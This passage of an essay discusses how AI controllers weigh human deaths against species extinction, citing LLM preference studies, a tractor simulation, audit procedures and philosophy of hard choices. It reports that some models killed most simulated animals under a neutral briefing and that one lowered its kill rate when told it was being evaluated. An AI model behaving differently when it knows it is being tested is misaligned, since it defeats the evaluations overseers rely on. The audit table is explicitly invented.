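Models can still contain useful information about what people want. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in features such as income, age at death and hardship at work. The researchers questioned the model before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned them.

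Two people shown the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 and a person agreed roughly two-thirds of the time, with a correlation of 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better guide to a person's choice than one other person's answer.

That doesn't mean GPT-5.4 understands a person better than other people do. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same story only 74% of the time, so any one stranger's answer is very noisy. GPT-5.4 was more consistent and usually picked the story most people would prefer. Adding a person's age, family situation and attitudes to its input did not noticeably improve its predictions.

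The model's exchange rates were less reliable than its predictions. When it answered without reasoning first, the amounts of income it would trade for a longer life or less hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, they differed from people's by 50% to 150%, even though reasoning had improved its predictions. Reasoning may therefore lead a model to treat lives in different countries more equally but match people less closely on another trade-off.

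Abdel Haq and colleagues studied choices about people's own lives, which are weak evidence of what strangers would give up for a fish. Their design is a good template for testing that question. A builder could ask several hundred people to choose between policies like P and F, put the same choices to a language model, and use the model to fill in more cases only if the two sets of exchange rates matched.

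### Paying fuel to spare an animal

A model's answers may not predict what it does when it controls something. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive simulated tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it with no fuel penalty, swerve around it or leave the pasture for a larger detour. Swerving usually took two units of fuel and sometimes none. Hitting a rock used up ten units, and the models almost never did it, so they understood the controls.

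The standard briefing told models that their score depended on crops, teamwork and "morality", which it left undefined. It did not mention animals. A neutral briefing removed the references to morality but kept an instruction to treat the shift as real. The table shows how often each model drove over the animals it met:

| Model | Briefing with morality | Neutral briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
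| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The moral briefing changed the behaviour of the models that reasoned before acting, but barely affected the two that could not reason. The models that reasoned still killed most of the animals under the neutral briefing, so reasoning alone was not enough to protect them. Under the moral briefing, turning off Haiku's reasoning raised its kill rate from 4.5% to 94.3%.

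Other text in the prompt could also weaken the instruction. The briefing contained four lines about how the tractor worked, including one about its ability to flatten most things for free. Without these lines, Sonnet 5's kill rate was about 3% instead of 18%, and Gemini's was about 4% instead of 39%. Gemini's rate stayed low when Brazilek and colleagues gave it a passage of the same length with no rules in it, so the length of the prompt was not the cause. No single line accounted for the effect. Software for a real dam would contain many pages of operating instructions, which could weaken a sentence about protecting fish in the same way.

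The amount of fuel needed to swerve had a smaller effect than the briefing. As it rose from one unit to eight, Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 17% to 39%. Terra swerved slightly less often but still spared about 95% of animals at eight units. The effect of fuel was statistically significant for four of the six models in this test.

These results don't fit a fixed exchange rate for animals. A driver minimising a weighted sum would always swerve when the detour involved no loss, keep swerving up to some level of loss, and then stop. Several models sometimes killed animals when they could have avoided it without loss, and Sonnet 5's choices changed gradually as the loss rose. Terra mostly gave up eight units to spare an animal under one briefing and spared none under the other, so its exchange rate depended as much on the briefing as on the model.

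All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that models were partly protecting the farmer's property, though some wild species might also count as pests. Models might therefore be less likely to protect the reservoir's fish, because it is wild and has no owner.

An obvious weakness of the simulation is that no animals were at risk and the models often called the task a game. Telling two Claude models that it was an evaluation lowered Sonnet 5's kill rate from 19% to 10% and had no clear effect on Haiku. Telling them that the score included the treatment of animals brought both below 1%. They could spare nearly every animal when the goal was explicit, which supports naming the fish in the objective instead of relying on "morality" to cover them.

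### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists, in no particular order, many considerations for the model to weigh, including the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and how many would suffer it, and rely on judgment for the weighing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec describe human safety and human rights as paramount.

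Neither document sets an exchange rate between people and animals, or between people and species. The general wording makes sense for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, because no single number would suit them all. But it doesn't settle the choice between P and F. Someone who holds that human safety is paramount could choose P, or accept F if the extra risk to each resident seemed small enough.

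A builder also can't assume that a model will apply such principles in a task that doesn't mention them. Under the neutral briefing in the tractor game, Claude Haiku 4.5 and all four OpenAI models ran over more than 80% of the animals they met.

### An audit procedure

Suppose the dam's builder wants a language model to recommend release policies. An auditor can estimate the *k* behind its recommendations and find out how stable it is:

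1. Ask inside the real prompt. The test should include the operating manual and every other instruction the model will have at the dam. The auditor should then remove parts of the prompt to see which ones change the answer.
2. State both outcomes in full. Each option should give the expected deaths and the extinction risk, so that the model knows what happens if it turns the other option down.
3. Change the wording and the order. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked models how much a user should receive for an hour's wait. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Llama 3.3 70B wanted €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found that some smaller models kept choosing the first of two hotel rooms whatever the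 rooms were like.
4. Change the quantities. With the gap in extinction risk fixed at one percentage point, the auditor raises the number of extra deaths under the safer policy for the fish until the model switches. Dividing that number by 0.01 gives *k*. If the gap doubles to two points, the switch should come at about twice as many deaths.
5. Include easy cases. When protecting the fish costs no lives, the model should always protect it. Cedro and colleagues found that models sometimes turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes.
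6. Change the price. If a policy costs more electricity with no other difference, the model should recommend it less often, and at some price it should stop. Reusens and colleagues had to drop some smaller models because their choices implied that they preferred to pay more.
7. Allow a neutral answer. A model that is neutral only near its switching point may be close to indifferent there. If it is neutral at every quantity, its forced choices are poor evidence of a rate.
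8. Compare answers with actions. The auditor should let the model operate a simulated dam with the same deaths and extinction risks, then calculate *k* from the releases it makes.

Each question needs many repetitions. Near the switching point, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten answers and five with a hundred.

An invented set of results shows how to read such an audit. Each row gives the number of extra deaths at which the model stops protecting the fish:

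| Version of the test | Extra deaths at the switch | *k* | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P listed first, one-point gap | 2.6 | 260 | F |
| F listed first, one-point gap | 1.7 | 170 | P |
| Average of both orders, two-point gap | 2.2 | 110 | P |
| Operating manual removed | 4.5 | 450 | F |
| Simulated dam | 0.4 | 40 | P |

Averaging the first two rows gives a *k* of 215, which would favour F by a small margin. The third row shows this figure is unreliable, because doubling the risk to the fish hardly changed the number of deaths the model would accept. The last row is the most worrying for the builder, because the model protects the fish much less when running the dam than when answering questions about it.

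A builder who got these results should not let the model set the exchange rate. The model could still read weather alerts and estimate flood risks, which people can check against measurements. Ordinary code could then apply a *k* chosen by an accountable body.

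## Deciding when defensible weights disagree

A public body could study all this evidence and still refuse to choose one value of *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction. Suppose it accepts any value from 131 to 508 as defensible. (These limits come from dividing two of LIME3's species prices by a rounded US value of a statistical life, and other sources gave values far outside them.) Policies P and F do equal harm when *k* is 200, so P does less harm at some values in the range and F does less at others.

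If the builder programmed the midpoint, about 320, the controller would follow F. But its output would look the same as if every permitted rate favoured F, so nobody reading it would learn that part of the range supports P.

### Why an optimiser misses a hard choice

Wang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two aren't equal, and argues that software built to optimise can't recognise such choices. A weighted sum gives each option a number, and one number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. With *k* at exactly 200, the controller would treat P and F as equal, so it would prefer P+, the version of P with 0.9 expected deaths, to F. People who find it hard to choose between P and F usually still find it hard to choose between P+ and F.

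A Pareto front, the list of all Pareto-optimal options, has the opposite fault of ranking nothing, so difficult trade-offs such as P against F appear beside outrageous ones. It could also include two options that everyone considers exactly equal. The dam can follow only one policy at a time, and Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that picking one from the front requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision.

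Ruth Chang and Bryce Goodman had already made a similar diagnosis. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Goodman points out that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces every good and bad feature of a result to one number. If some options are on a par, as Chang believes, no such number describes them correctly. Goodman's example is software that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness and proved that three of the main conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman thinks people must commit to one definition, which engineers can then build into the system. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants the machine to recognise hard choices and then, as Wang quotes her, "halt its processing and await human input".

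Wang agrees that current systems miss hard choices but criticises both arguments. Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, and Goodman, writing before ChatGPT, discusses only two kinds of machine learning. A chatbot asked about P and F may well answer that the choice is hard. Wang replies that the chatbot is predicting text, and that no study has shown a language model telling hard choices apart from ties. Chang and Goodman also don't explain why a machine needs to recognise hard choices, when older software made decisions for people for decades without recognising them.

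Wang answers that experts could agree, with complete certainty, that several sets of weights are permissible. A system with only one set would then misrepresent their view, even though they all agree. Wang also suggests that people would distrust an agent that never found anything hard, but this reason is weaker, since few people distrust a thermostat or a tax calculator for that.

Wang also complains that Chang and Goodman offer no constructive proposal, but that is less true than it was. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to build tools that flag hard choices. If two job applicants were on a par, for example, the software would prompt the hiring committee to decide which qualities matter most. The project uses only simplified models.

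### Acting only where the weightings agree

Wang proposes running several versions of the scoring rule side by side, each with its own exact weights. If they all prefer the same option, the system takes it. If they all report a tie, it treats the options as equal. If they disagree, it flags a hard choice. For the reservoir, the total harm in deaths at four permitted rates is:

| Policy | *k* = 131 | *k* = 200 | *k* = 300 | *k* = 508 |
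|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.93 | 7 | 10 | 16.24 |
| P+ | 4.83 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 16.14 |
| M | 5.31 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 15.11 |
| F | 5.62 | 7 | 9 | 13.16 |

P beats F in the first column and loses in the last two, so the controller flags the choice. If P+ becomes available, it beats P in every version, so the controller can drop P. But F still beats P+ at rates above 210, so the choice between P+ and F remains hard.

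The method also rejects extreme trade-offs that a Pareto front would keep, such as letting 3,000 people die to reduce the extinction risk from 2% to 1.9%. Even if one extinction counts as much as 508 deaths, reducing its risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth only about half a death.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests related designs, such as giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single figure to make hard choices visible. Engineers already use similar mathematics when they don't know the right weights. Wang stresses that the interpretation is different here, because there may be no right weight to find, and more data would not shrink the range.

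Wang hasn't tested the idea, and it would be slower and more expensive than a single score. The builder also has to include enough versions. For example, a policy with 1.8 deaths and a 2.5% extinction risk would be best at rates between 160 and 240, but a system that tried only rates of 131 and 508 would never rank it first.

### Should the controller ever choose M?

M is not the best policy at any rate, but neither P nor F beats it at every rate. M does better than P at rates above 225 and better than F at rates below about 183. Whether M is acceptable therefore depends on whether the controller requires an option to be the best at some rate, or only requires that no single alternative beat it at every rate.

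The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values, and that a rational act then needs to be only "admissible", not optimal. Under his rule, E-admissibility, an option must be best under at least one permitted weighting, so M is excluded. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, contrasts this rule with maximality, which rejects an option only if some single alternative beats it under every weighting, and so keeps M. The paper states both rules for people unsure of the probabilities, but they also apply to exchange rates.

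The difference disappears if the operator may draw lots, because a draw that picks P 60% of the time and F otherwise beats M at every rate. Schervish and colleagues show that the two rules always agree when such draws are allowed, provided the range includes its endpoints.

Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, prefers maximality and doubts that a mixture nobody can choose should count against an option. If the law forbade the dam's operator to draw lots, no available option would beat M at every rate. Bradley also distinguishes rejecting some options from endorsing the rest. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu hasn't said that the other dishes are equally good. Maximality works well for rejecting options in this way. Levi's rule is better for the final choice, because an operator who chose M could not name any permitted rate at which it was the best policy,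 and would find that hard to explain at an inquiry.

A more cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst result across the range is least bad. It works badly here because the choice depends on the unit of measurement. If totals are measured in deaths, every policy's total is worst at *k* = 508, and the rule picks F. If they are measured in extinctions, by dividing each total by *k*, every total is worst at *k* = 131, and the rule picks P. This problem doesn't arise when only the probabilities are in doubt, because the unit of value then stays fixed.

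### Two swaps that add up to a loss

Accepting any option that passes such a test is risky when decisions come in sequence. Like the operator who gave up P+ for F and then F for P, the controller could make two swaps, each supported by some rate in the range, and end up with a policy that is worse at every rate than the one it started with. Software that replans every hour could repeat this many times. Philosophers call this a money pump, because in the usual example the agent pays a little at each step.

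In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described a simple remedy for artificial agents: never take an option worse than one already turned down. A controller that has given up P+ may keep F but may not move to P. Thornley notes that the remedy never makes an agent act against its preferences, because it only rules out some of the options between which the agent had no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on his work to argue that a rational agent, or a well-designed AI system, need not maximise a single utility function.

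Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects to rules of this kind. He holds that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so options that are no longer available should make no difference. Under Thornley's remedy, two controllers with the same forecasts and the same available options could act differently because one of them had once turned down P+. Gustafsson's principle is attractive as an account of perfect rationality, but it gives a dam builder little reason to leave out the memory of rejected options if leaving it out lets people die for no benefit.

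The remedy also has practical limits. Suppose one agency runs two dams, each with its own endemic fish. At the first dam, it can choose P+ or F and chooses F. At the second, it can choose P or F and chooses P. Together these choices cause 4 expected deaths and 0.05 expected extinctions. Choosing P+ at the first dam and F at the second would have caused 3.9 expected deaths and the same expected extinctions. A controller that recorded only the options rejected at its own dam would not detect the better combination, so the agency has to compare combinations of choices across both dams.

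A long memory also removes much of the freedom that a range of rates seemed to offer. Once the controller has chosen F over P+, it must treat P as though *k* were at least 200 for as long as that refusal counts. After enough refusals, it may behave much like a controller with a single rate, but that rate will depend on the order in which the options arrived.

### Hare's sugar

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) introduced a further puzzle, which arises when outcomes are uncertain. In a version for the reservoir, a fault has scrambled the labels on two backup programs. One runs P and the other runs F, and the operator thinks the left-hand program is equally likely to be running either. The left-hand program also sounds a siren that reduces expected deaths by 0.1, whichever policy it runs.

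The left-hand program seems the obvious choice because the siren is an improvement with no downside, but there is an argument for having no preference. If the operator found the right labels and learned that the left-hand program runs P, the choice would be between P+ and F, which tie at a rate of 210. If it runs F, the choice would be between F with a siren and P, which tie at 190. Both rates are inside the permitted range, so the operator would face a hard choice and have no preference in either case. Someone who knows this in advance might conclude that they should have no preference now.

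Hare advises taking the sugar, which here is the siren. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports comparing options by the chances of each result, even when some results can't be compared. The left-hand program offers a 50% chance each of P and F, both with a siren, while the right-hand program offers the same chances without one. This argument is persuasive for the controller because the left-hand program has 1.9 expected deaths and the right-hand one has 2, both with an extinction risk of 2.5%, so every permitted rate favours the left. The builder should therefore check whether the permitted rates agree on the expected totals, rather than in each scenario separately.

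Such cases remain a problem for the general theory. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, used a money-pump argument against Hare's rule. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines the rule to avoid this argument by using every coherent way of completing the agent's ranking. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for people with such gaps in their preferences can simultaneously meet a handful of conditions that each look plausible.

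### What to do after the flag goes up

More facts can sometimes settle a hard choice without changing the weights. F would be the better choice at every permitted rate if better flood models lowered the estimate of expected deaths under F from 3 to 2.3, and P would be if a river survey lowered the estimate of extinction risk under P from 3% to 2.35%. The controller can calculate these thresholds and report which measurement is worth paying for. If neither estimate is likely to reach its threshold, further research only delays the decision.

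Choosing the reversible option is good advice when only one option does permanent harm, but deaths and extinctions are both permanent. The operator can still look for ways to make one of these harms less likely to be permanent. Suppose a population bred in tanks could restore the species after three out of four extinctions in the river. The gap in permanent extinction risk between P and F would shrink from one percentage point to a quarter of a point, and P would be the better choice at every permitted rate.

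Chang recommends referring the choice to a person, but that takes time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in the five seconds that a distracted passenger might need to look up and understand the road. Wang adds that a car may face hard choices so often that handing them over would defeat the purpose of automating it and create serious dangers. The people responsible for a car therefore have to settle its weights before anyone drives it, and can review the recorded cases afterwards.

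A reservoir controller can refer the choice between P and F to people and keep operating the gates in the meantime, because the choice is about a standing policy and can wait for a meeting. The river keeps flowing while people deliberate, so halting isn't enough, and someone also has to set an interim policy and a deadline. If the figures for P and F cover one year, three months under F instead of P adds half an expected death, and three months under P instead of F adds a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk.

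Chang would not accept a good prediction in place of referral. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she holds that machines can predict what people would commit to but can't make the commitment for them. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares such machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. Even if the parents choose well, the child never gets to decide. Kozlovski's *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (2023) extends the point to societies, which also shape themselves by deciding whom to put first. At the dam there is also a simpler reason for referral, which is that the software has no authority to impose a *k* of 300 on the valley, even if it correctly predicts that a regulator would choose that value.

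Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sees an advantage in letting machines make some tragic choices, because it can be good if no one is responsible for them. This argument has some appeal for a driver with half a second to react, but much less for officials who have months to decide how much danger other people should face.

Drawing lots is quick and easy. Chang thinks that being on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin between two options, although a coin would be fine if they were incomparable. Wang accepts random picking in some hard choices, minor ones such as where to go on holiday, and notes that it partly releases the chooser from accountability. Lots are a reasonable way to share a scarce good among people with equal claims, but residents and a fish species don't have claims of that kind. A public body that tossed a coin over two lives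 would also probably lose the valley's trust. A lottery makes more sense as a last resort when a deadline passes without a decision.

For the reservoir, the best response is usually for the public body to fix a rate in advance by picking one value within the range, giving its reasons and setting a review date. This is close to what Goodman recommends. It also makes the supposed hard limit on AI less severe than it sounds, because software can carry out a commitment that it could not have made. A single rate prevents the losing swaps, and it meets a commenter's objection on McCay's post that taking incommensurable values seriously would leave people permanently paralysed. But if several rates are defensible, the body should present its figure as a choice rather than as the one correct rate.

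### Who may set the range

The endpoints of a range of weights can decide the policy, just as a single weight can. With a range of 131 to 195, the controller would follow P without flagging anything. With 215 to 508, it would follow F. A consultant who trimmed a few "extreme" values could determine the dam's policy without ever having to defend a value of *k*.

Chang developed her account of hard choices for a single person or authority. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to groups whose members have different interests and different amounts of power, and concludes that the weighing is then inherently political. It asks developers to pledge to the people affected how the system is supposed to operate. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a question of governance, which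 requires asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

At the reservoir, the residents bear the risk of death, people across the country value the fish, and the owner earns money from the water. A vote in the valley alone might set *k* close to zero, while a national vote might set it very high, since most voters would be protecting the fish without sharing the residents' risk. The owner would favor whichever range suits its turbines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the standards for a system in a particular role. Full agreement is unlikely here, so a regulator answerable to both the valley and the wider public is more realistic. The residents' limit on individual risk should apply first, so that no permitted rate can override it.

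The regulator also has to word its consultation carefully. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, find that people's moral judgments differ depending on whether they are judging a human, an AI system or the system's designers. Residents may therefore give a different range if they are asked what they would do at the gates than if they are asked what the controller should do, or what its builder should be allowed to program. The last question is closest to what the regulator is deciding.

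### What the system should record

For each flagged choice, the log should contain:

- the expected deaths and extinction risk of every option, kept separate, with the forecasts behind them;
- the range of rates in force, who approved it and when;
- the rates at which each option wins, and the rate at which the leading options tie;
- the options turned down earlier, including those at other dams under the same agency;
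- the interim policy, the deadline and the name of whoever made the final decision;
- how they settled it, whether by new facts, a fixed rate, deliberation or a lottery, with the random draw if there was one.

The last item helps anyone who later learns from the log avoid misreading the choice. Wang points out that a person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it all along, come to prefer it by thinking harder, or picked it arbitrarily, and the booking looks the same in each case. If the operator chose F by lottery and the log recorded only "F", an auditor would infer that someone valued the fish at 200 deaths or more. A model trained on that log could then apply the same rate at other dams.
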